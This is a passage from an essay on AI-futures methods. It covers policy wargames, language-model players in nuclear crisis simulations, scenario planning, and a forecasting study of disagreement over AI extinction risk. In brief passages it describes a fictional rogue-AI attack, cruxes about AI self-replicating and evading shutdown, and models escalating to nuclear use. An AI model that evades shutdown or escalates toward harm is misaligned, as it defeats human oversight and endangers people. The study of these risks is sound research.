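RAND's Infinite Potential games are among the simplest. They use a format called "The Day After", which RAND first applied to subjects such as nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs in 1995 of a game about a future conflict with Iran.

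*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours as members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which recommends a course of action to the president. Each player represents the interests of one office but doesn't have to imitate whoever holds it. An expert briefs the players on a crisis and answers their questions. A facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, then leads a discussion of objectives and options.

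In the second turn, the expert reports how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again. In the final debrief, the facilitator asks the players to judge their earlier decisions and, in some games, to work out what could have prevented the crisis.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The designers write both turns in advance, so nobody has to work out the consequences of the players' advice.

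Other games need an adjudicator to decide the consequences of each action. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such game, Intelligence Rising, in detail. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, choose up to two policy actions of any kind, and divide their research effort among the available AI technologies. They make these choices without knowing what the other teams have chosen that turn, and can keep their own choices secret afterwards.

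The facilitator then resolves all the actions at once, using judgement, dice, and each team's scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power. For example, if the Chinese government tries to steal Alphabet's research, the result depends on both sides' cyber power and a dice roll. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, another roll helps decide whether it is safe.

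### Where different views can enter

Opposed roles are the most obvious source of variety. Someone playing a company will look for a way around a regulation that the government team thought was sound. The role is assigned, like that of a devil's advocate, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that people don't engage fully with an assigned critic. A rival team may be harder to dismiss, because it can act on its disagreement and the other teams then have to deal with the result.

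Organisers can also vary the players. Across four runs of Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues filled 50 places, 17 with current or former US officials and the rest with analysts. One run had eleven analysts and one official, while another had eleven officials and no analysts. Comparing these two runs might show whether officials see the crisis differently, but the designers also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which could explain any difference instead. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes role-play exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members.

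Rival adjudicators are a less common option. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes differed over how to resolve the same kind of action, such as a government's attempt to nationalise a company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count this as a limitation because it makes the games harder to compare, but such differences could also be useful. If two adjudicators ruled separately on a proposed treaty, and one thought it would hold while the other expected it to collapse, the organiser would have a disagreement worth reporting and could continue the game with either ruling.

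A second adjudicator adds time and cost. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, describes seminars that tried using language models to speed up adjudication. Faster adjudication might make a second ruling practical, although two rulings from similar models would be less independent than they looked.

Players have much less influence over the opening situation. In the Infinite Potential games, the crisis happens 12 to 18 months from now in a world that is otherwise much like today's. A player who thinks the crisis couldn't happen that way still has to respond to it, unless the organiser gives players a right to refuse the premise.

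### Lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The groups came mainly from Europe and North America and from circles already interested in AI risk. All five games held at conferences took place at effective altruism events, and members of that movement tend to be very concerned about AI risk.

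The teams usually formed an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, which raced each other. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the one ahead to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. The teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, and when they did, somebody often broke the agreement. Facilitators offered the deploying team a chance to delay in almost every game, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. The better endings nearly always involved coordination between states, and some followed a decision to pause before anyone reached the final level of technology.

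Several of these patterns follow at least partly from the rules.

| Pattern in play | Rule or instruction behind it |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| Nationalising AI companies works better in China | American attempts have to pass extra checks |
| Elections disrupt American strategy | Dice help decide a US election every two turns |
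| Companies neglect safety until the end | The victory conditions encourage them to reach the final technology |
| The Chinese government and company act as one team | None, since the facilitators introduce them as separate teams |

The last pattern is the most informative about the players, because nobody told them to cooperate. But it is evidence of how mostly Western players imagine China, not of how Chinese officials and executives would behave. The facilitators themselves doubt that players who portray a country confidently do so accurately.

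The evidence also comes from few observers. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, which means that much of the remaining evidence depends on memory. To reduce their influence on one another, each listed lessons separately, and a colleague who had facilitated none of the games then led a session to combine the lists. The precaution was sensible, but they had been exchanging experiences for years and acknowledge that their reflections are not independent.

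Intelligence Rising aims both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and these aims can conflict. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they expected. The designers now think this pace was surprisingly accurate. Even so, players who leave the game more open to the idea of rapid change have been influenced as the designers intended, and have learned little about whether rapid change is likely.

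The facilitators changed their minds too. They became more worried that a race could cause a war, and more willing to accept China winning the race if Western states kept their autonomy. This was partly because players acting as the Chinese government tended to take safety seriously. The players' behavior is weak evidence about the real China, but the games may have been a good way to notice that a race has outcomes worse than losing.

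### RAND's games and the missing control group

In the four Robot Insurgency games, the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If they thought it was China, they wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they thought it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought the United States could hardly do both, so they asked for better ways to trace an attack. They also identified measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A forecast doesn't provide this kind of practical advice about what to do while the main question is still unanswered.

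RAND later combined observations from 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, that used five other scenarios. Two concerned energy, one in Europe and one in Korea, and the other three were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. The researchers collected the capabilities and plans that players thought they would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control were at risk.

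RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on societal conflict covers seven further games, played between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI, including anger over job losses, through an information campaign and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players found it hard to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They thought the hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. They also found gaps in coordination between federal and state governments and between the United States and its allies.

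RAND describes no control group for these games, so we can't tell how much the role-play contributed. The players might have made the same recommendations after reading the briefing and talking for two hours without roles. An organiser could test this by giving some groups the game and others only the briefing, then having judges compare the recommendations without knowing which group wrote them. If the recommendations were equally good, the role-play would be hard to justify as research, though it might still be good training.

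Controlled games are possible but unusual. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, used a series of crisis games as an experiment in which experienced national-security players had different levels of knowledge. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article in the magazine War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed lack sufficient control baselines. With human players, the main obstacle is cost, since a proper experiment may need dozens of groups.

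### AI players as a test of the rules

Language models make games easy to repeat, so designers can change one rule and play again. League and Dawson tried this with two invented nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. In the first version, the AI players set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

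A single instruction therefore seems to have mattered more than a change in the military balance. But League and Dawson played each version only a few times. Even if nuclear weapons had been used in all of three runs with the instruction and none of three without it, that split would occur by chance one time in twenty. They also say they can't tell from their games whether escalation comes from the objectives or from the models.

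Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie gave the opposing explanation in an earlier War on the Rocks essay, arguing that language models learn from texts that contain a lot about coercion and deterrence but little about de-escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some support. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of their games. None ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

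Payne's results also depend on the set-up. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Another rule occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents. This rule caused both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose that option deliberately, and it did so once.

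League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, because their players started without set goals and could write any move they liked. A better test would combine the two differences:

| | Moves from a menu | Free-form moves |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit objective | Version A | Version B |
| No set objective | Version C | Version D |

If the objective causes escalation, A and B should both escalate more than C and D. If the menu causes it, A and C should escalate more than B and D. The designers would need many runs of each version, and they would need several different models because repeating a game with one model only measures that model's bias more precisely.

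Even a perfect experiment of this sort would mainly provide evidence about the models. *Human vs. Machine* compared simulated players with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation.

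The sensitivity to rules is still a warning for designers of human games. Intelligence Rising also has explicit victory conditions, and its main lesson is that races are dangerous. Someone could play it with and without those conditions, changing nothing else, and compare how often the blocs attack each other. AI players could help choose which rules to test with people, who are slower and more expensive.

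### One storyline or several

Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising produced many different stories from similar openings. A designer can instead vary the opening. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, described an earlier experiment in which AI players began each game with no prior conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack. A set of written scenarios also varies the starting situation, but without players.

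The alternative to a set of scenarios is a single detailed storyline, such as AI 2027. Detail lets critics examine every step and makes an unfamiliar future easier to imagine, but it also makes the story less likely to come true. If a storyline has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has only about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰). Readers may still find it more believable than a vague outline, because each step seems reasonable.

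Avin (2024) warns in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that popular fiction about AI can anchor people to extreme or misleading stories and keep more nuanced ones from getting attention. A scenario based on forecasts has better support than a novel, but it could have the same effect on readers who remember the plot but not the probabilities.

Planners write several scenarios to test a decision against each. The best-known example is Royal Dutch Shell. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Shell used scenario planning to do much better than its competitors in the 1973 oil crisis. The case made the method popular with businesses, although one company's success is poor evidence that the method generally works.

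### How two axes produce four futures

Planners often build scenarios by listing the main uncertainties and choosing the two that seem most important and least predictable. They draw these as crossing axes, with an extreme outcome at each end. Each quarter of the diagram becomes a scenario, and the planners write a story explaining how the world got there.

For AI, the axes might be the speed of progress (fast or slow) and control of the leading systems (a few companies or many). A government considering a safety agreement with the three largest AI companies could then test the agreement in each of the four futures. It might work in both futures where a few companies control the leading systems and fail in both where many do. The planners would learn that the speed of progress matters less to this plan than they had thought, and that they should watch how many companies can build advanced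 systems.

The weakness is that all four futures share every other assumption. Eight uncertainties with two possible answers each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Two axes cover four of these combinations and hold the other six uncertainties fixed. If the planners assume that the United States and China remain rivals, a plan that succeeds in all four futures will look robust even if it depends on that rivalry.

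Planners can do better without writing more scenarios. The four futures below vary three uncertainties:

| Future | Progress | Control | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast | A few companies | Cooperate |
| B | Fast | Many companies | Compete |
| C | Slow | A few companies | Compete |
| D | Slow | Many companies | Cooperate |

Any two of the columns still include all four combinations of their answers, but planners can no longer attribute a failure to one cause so easily. If the safety agreement fails only in future B, the reason could be any two of that future's conditions, or all three together. Planners would also have to replace any implausible combinations.

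Another way to choose the uncertainties is to start from cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute. Two forecasters might disagree about AGI because one thinks that skill at programming will carry over to other kinds of research and the other doesn't. The planners would then write a scenario for each possibility. Planners usually choose axes based on what they themselves consider important. Starting from actual disagreements makes the set more likely to include a future that each side takes seriously, though the planners will still miss any assumption that both sides share.

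### Using independent teams

The planners could also ask several teams to write scenarios separately, without giving them common axes. The teams should differ in their disciplines and sources, and should finish before they read one another's work. Similarly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run their own games so that everyone can compare the lessons.

Separate teams may still make the same assumptions, especially if they have all read the same forecasts. The organiser can look for these by listing each scenario's assumptions and marking those that appear in all of them. One team then writes an extra scenario in which a marked assumption is false. For instance, if every team has assumed that investment in AI keeps growing, the extra scenario might begin with a collapse in funding. The organiser can also measure how varied the set is, but listing shared assumptions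 is a good start and requires no mathematics.

RAND's series would be a good candidate for this exercise. Its scenarios range from energy in Korea to a robot insurgency, but in all of them AGI advances faster than governance. This is a reasonable choice for researchers who want to prepare governments for a crisis, but it means that players will tend to find governments unprepared in every scenario. Their agreement on this point therefore adds little to what the designers assumed. Adding a scenario in which governments regulated early and AGI arrived late would let players look for the drawbacks of preparing too much.

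## Adversarial collaboration and the search for cruxes

Planners who want to build scenarios around a real dispute first have to find out what it depends on. Opponents can do this together through adversarial collaboration, a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes a technique in which investigators with clashing models jointly design studies to test their competing predictions. Each opponent says in advance what evidence would count against their own view, which a red team never has to do.

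Psychologists can often run the experiment they agree on. Nobody can run one on the year 2100, so forecasters who disagree about the long-term effects of AI look for cruxes that will resolve within a few years. The procedure has five steps:

1. An organiser recruits people whose forecasts of some distant event are far apart.
2. Each side states the other's case, and the other side says whether the statement is fair. A neutral moderator may enforce this.
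3. The two sides propose cruxes.
4. Everyone forecasts how likely each crux is, and how likely the distant event would be if the crux happened.
5. The two sides publish the results together, including whatever they still dispute.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first tried to get opponents in the AI debate to persuade one another in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran in four stages from June to October 2022. The 169 forecasters included superforecasters and experts on particular risks. They worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

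The AI experts and the superforecasters did not persuade each other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the experts' median forecasts were 12 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3 percent for human extinction from AI. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13 and 0.38 percent.

Several readers and participants blamed the tournament rather than the limits of debate. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many forecasters had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant reported that team discussion faded as the tournament went on. Another said he had seen nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and had been unprepared to explain his own view that people underrated AI.

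The two groups disagreed about extinction but often agreed about near-term progress in AI, which both underestimated. Superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that later occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source.

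These errors are a reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but they don't show that the experts were right about extinction. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

FRI ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023, partly to answer criticisms of the tournament. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had given extinction from AI less than a 1 percent chance in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of extinction above 10 percent.

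All 22 forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that would keep the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

The study lasted eight weeks. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, in which the pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk, and most attended three question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

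Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and used four questions for forecasts of about an hour.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
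| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Nearly all the movement in percentage points was on the concerned side, but in odds the two medians moved by similar proportions. The concerned median's odds fell by 25 percent, and the sceptical median's rose by about 20 percent. The sceptics' mean fell, however, so the direction of their movement depends on whether a reader uses the median or the mean.

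The debate may not have caused much of this. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy responses to AI, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments were beginning to react. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. FRI had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating.

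### Did the two sides understand each other?

In a survey at the end, each side listed the three best arguments for both positions. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each side mostly described the other's arguments as the other side would have. For example, both sides reported that sceptics doubt theoretical arguments without real-life examples and think that killing every human would be hard.

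The concerned side's list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised the concerned position, although it mirrors their own argument that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

The choice between these two starting points can produce most of the disagreement by itself. Suppose extinction requires five failures, each with a 30 percent chance given the ones before it. The chance of extinction is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. Now suppose survival requires five successes, each with a 90 percent chance given the ones before it. The chance of survival is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, which leaves about a 41 percent chance of extinction. Neither set of starting numbers looks extreme. One concerned participant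 described the whole debate in roughly these terms, as "default-success" against "default-failure" reasoning.

The participants could repeat most of each other's arguments, but some may still have missed how the other side put those arguments together. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that understanding may go deeper than the ability to summarise.

### How to measure a crux

A useful crux has an uncertain outcome that would change someone's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues combine both requirements in a measure called value of information (VOI). Let U be the distant event and C the crux. The measure starts from entropy, which is a person's uncertainty about an event to which they give probability p:

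H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log (1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. The value of information is the amount by which a person can expect their uncertainty about U to fall once they learn whether C has happened:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U | C)) − P(¬C) × H(P(U | ¬C))

Here P(U | C) is the probability of U if C happens, ¬C means that C does not happen, and the logarithms are to base 10. The most anyone could gain is H(P(U)), by learning from an oracle whether U will happen. The study also gives each value as a percentage of this maximum.

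Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much closer a crux would bring two people. If they give U probabilities p and q, their disagreement is

D = (p − q) × [log (p / (1 − p)) − log (q / (1 − q))]

To get this number, take the log score that each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, and add the two gains together. Then

VOD = D now − w × (D if C happens) − (1 − w) × (D if C does not happen)

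The weight w is a compromise between their two probabilities for C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they can expect to disagree less after the crux resolves, and a negative one means more. The logarithms give weight to changes in small probabilities, because Rosenberg and colleagues think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent.

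Suppose Maya is worried about AI and Tom is not. Their crux is whether, by 2030, an independent laboratory will find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux happens | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 35% | 11% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 2% |

The last row follows from the others. Maya's figure, for instance, is 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 10 = 20 percent.

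Resolving the crux would lower Maya's entropy from 0.217 to an average of 0.197, so its value to her is 0.020, or 9 percent of the maximum. Tom's entropy would fall from 0.043 to an average of 0.037. The crux is worth only 0.006 to him, but that is 13 percent of his maximum because he starts with much less uncertainty.

Their disagreement, D, is 0.196 now. It would be 0.153 if the crux happened and 0.094 if it did not. A compromise weight of 21 percent on the crux happening gives an expected disagreement of 0.106 and a VOD of 0.089. Learning the outcome would remove 46 percent of their disagreement on average, far more than any question did for the typical pair in FRI's study.

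### Why some cruxes bring people together

Maya and Tom would both accept this crux as a fair test, but each expects only the other's forecast to change on average. Maya expects to stay at 20 percent on average because her forecast is already the average of what she would think in the two cases. By her probabilities, Tom's forecast will rise from 2 percent to an average of 5 percent. Tom expects to stay at 2 percent on average and thinks Maya's forecast will fall to an average of 12.5 percent.

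If they gave the crux the same probability, w, the expected gap in percentage points would not shrink at all. Write p₁ and q₁ for their forecasts if the crux happens, and p₀ and q₀ for their forecasts if it does not. Then

w × (p₁ − q₁) + (1 − w) × (p₀ − q₀) = p − q

The logarithmic measure can't fall in this case either. So a crux can bring two people closer together in expectation only if they disagree about how likely it is. An organiser can use this to discard weak candidates before anyone spends an hour on the conditional forecasts.

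This helps to explain why FRI found that a crux tended to bring the groups together if it was a bad event that the concerned side thought more likely than the sceptics did, because the concerned side would worry less if it didn't happen. A crux tended to push the groups apart if it was a good event that the concerned side thought more likely, because they would worry more if it didn't happen.

| Crux, resolving by 2030 | Sceptics' median chance | Concerned median chance | Expected disagreement, median pair |
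|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 5.4% less |
| The compute needed for leading performance in a major area falls a hundredfold within a month | 2% | 15% | 1.4% less |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 25% | 0.1% less |
| AI policies listed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy take effect | 15% | 65% | 7.1% more |
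| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates of AI risk | 3% | 20% | 10.3% more |

The best crux in the table concerns tests by METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group. FRI reports that it should narrow the gap between the pair of participants at the median, a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. FRI got that figure by applying the 5.35 percent fall in the logarithmic measure to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps instead gives about 21.7, a reduction of 1.0 points.

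If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, this pair would move further apart, with the concerned participant raising their estimate to 30.5 percent and the sceptic only to 0.22 percent. If evaluators find nothing, the concerned participant would lower theirs to 19.4 percent and the sceptic would stay at about 0.2 percent, so the expected convergence comes from this case. The median sceptic would react more strongly to a positive finding than this sceptic, raising their estimate tenfold to 1 percent, but gives such a finding only a 1 percent chance.

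### What would change each side's mind

For both sceptics and concerned participants, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would, in 2030, put the probability of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. The concerned participants' question was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate at all in response to the alignment researchers.

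Although this looks like tribal loyalty, Rosenberg and colleagues prefer a more charitable explanation. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too, whereas you learn much less when people whose reasoning you distrust change theirs. Under either explanation, a question whose answer depends on the views of one camp's allies is a poor shared test.

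Six questions, some on popular topics, had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group. They included whether US growth would reach 4 percent, whether AI would write academic articles and successful apps, and whether the US government would require testing before deployment. Much public argument about AI may therefore be about questions whose answers would not change either side's mind about extinction.

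Poor wording explains some of the zeros. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. But the question required four peer-reviewed demonstrations, and one concerned participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce to mean much. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong objected that one criterion in another set was much harder to meet than the rest and would take a team of human engineers.

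A question can also be too neutral. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports part of an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness. It explains that when every theory must make a prediction about the same experiment, the researchers may settle on testing something peripheral to the theories. Forecasters who insist on a crux that can be resolved by clear criteria by 2030 may likewise choose a question far from what they actually disagree about.

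### How reliable the conditional forecasts are

FRI asked participants for P(C) and P(U | C) and calculated P(U | ¬C) from their overall forecast. This saves time but magnifies errors. If someone gives a crux an 80 percent chance, a mistake of one point in P(U | C) changes the calculated P(U | ¬C) by four points in the other direction. Some answers were also incoherent. For example, if a crux has a 50 percent chance and catastrophe is 60 percent likely if it happens, the overall chance of catastrophe must be at least 30 percent, so an overall forecast of 25 percent is impossible. The organisers dropped 13 incoherent answers, about 2 percent of the total.

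A bigger worry is that answers changed with the time people spent on them. One question concerned "escalating warning shots", two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant gave catastrophe a 37 percent chance if this happened. When the organisers asked again and allowed an hour, the median fell to 17 percent, lower than the group's overall forecast. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 percent, partly because a visible disaster might provoke an effective response.

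People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of new attention from policymakers.

The averages also hide disagreement within each camp. Some concerned participants would be less worried if evaluators found dangerous abilities by 2030, because that would show that testing worked. If the economy grew more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, ten participants would see it as a sign of higher risk, eight as a sign of lower risk, and four as neither. Each side had only 11 people, so most of the rankings between cruxes could easily change in another sample.

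### Closer agreement over a thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. The resulting survey covered extinction from AI, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When at least one of these outcomes occurs | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
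| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

Over the whole period, the sceptics gave about a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome and the concerned group about 40 percent. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90 percent chance and the concerned group 88 percent. But they differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median date was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and possibly a decision not to deploy powerful systems widely.

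The two groups do agree more closely, but on a different question. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned median was about 170 times the sceptical one. Adding less extreme outcomes cuts this ratio to about 5, and extending the period cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, adding those outcomes widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrows it. Groups with similar totals can also worry about different outcomes. The concerned median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12 percent, while the sceptical median was 0.02 percent.

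A government deciding what to do this decade still has to know which group is right about timing. One sceptic, however, thought even a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity was far too high and called for the same response as a 25 percent chance. If others agreed, the two sides could support the same policy while their forecasts still differed.

### Does the study show that debate does not move people?

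Rosenberg and colleagues observe that thoughtful people engaged with one another for a long time and converged very little. This is good evidence about these 22 people, but how FRI chose them limits how far it generalises. The sceptics came from a tournament designed to persuade them, and anyone it had moved above 1 percent would not have qualified. The organisers picked the concerned participants partly for their ability to present their side's views. People between 1 and 10 percent, who may be the easiest to move, were largely absent.

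The participants also had little new to learn from one another. The arguments were years old, and no decisive experiment took place during the eight weeks. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can't coherently expect to move up much, because anyone who saw more than a 10 percent chance of later rising to 1 percent would already have to be above 0.1 percent.

Robert Aumann's theorem on disagreement seems to count against this defence, but it assumes identical priors (the beliefs people hold before seeing the evidence), which is doubtful in practice. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts, Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors cannot disagree once their probabilities, and their rationality, are common knowledge among them. FRI's participants plainly lacked identical priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes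 slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

Discussion does change minds on other subjects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which a conversation with an AI system, tailored to each person's reasons, substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The difference may be that a conspiracy theory often rests on claims that people can check today, whereas nobody can yet check whether AI will develop dangerous goals.

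*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34 percent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said that nobody had, and 41 percent called it complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. These are self-reports, and scientists who spent years on a joint project have a reason to think it achieved something. But their answers suggest that a single probability may be too crude to record what people learn.

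A commenter on FRI's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a record of good predictions, it is probably not good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. Another thought that the concerned side needs long arguments because it predicts a break with history and has to explain why. The first commenter's point has some force, but the superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within about two years, and the follow-up to the tournament suggests that they did badly on AI. The concerned group could also reply that the sceptics' arguments failed to persuade them.

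### Recruitment, money and unequal hours

Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended participants for the concerned group and some of the reading for the sceptics. Under the rules, researchers at the foundation would also judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. This gave the foundation a large role in a dispute on which many of its staff had views.

The main result is that the sceptics barely changed their views after reading the recommended material and questioning the experts, which a biased funder would not have wanted. It is harder to rule out that the funder influenced how the study was framed. The study focused on AI catastrophe by 2100 and what would change people's minds about it, and a different funder might have started from present harms or from the benefits of AI.

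The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had extra reading and question sessions, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The group that worked less moved further in percentage points, so the study provides no evidence that more hours produce more agreement. We also can't tell from it how far the concerned group would have moved if they had worked as long as the sceptics. A repeat could set the same hours for everyone and give the concerned side its own reading list, with question sessions led by sceptical economists or historians of technology.

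### Clearer disagreement as a result

Adversarial collaboration can be worthwhile even if nobody changes their mind. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates rest on forecasts that participants rarely state, and that the tournament was meant to make these forecasts explicit. *Improving judgments of existential risk* had earlier argued that tournaments should reward people for finding early-warning signs and writing explanations that help policymakers recognise them.

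By that standard, the 2023 study had some success. It gives a funder who wants to reduce this disagreement a reason to pay for tests of dangerous abilities before funding another study of AI's effect on growth. It also shows that the two groups differ more about timing and what counts as evidence than about whether powerful AI will arrive.

The list of cruxes is less useful for resolving the dispute. The best one is expected to remove about a twentieth of the disagreement, and the combined effect of several is unknown because FRI did not ask for forecasts conditional on combinations of events. Adding the separate percentages would count some evidence twice, since an AI system that can write and deploy better AI is also more likely to pass a test of self-replication.

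Most of the cruxes resolve by 2030, and FRI could then ask the same 22 people for new forecasts. If someone said in 2023 that a negative result would lower their forecast from 23 to 19 percent, FRI could check whether it did. This would test whether people know what would change their minds, which the method depends on.

### Help from AI systems

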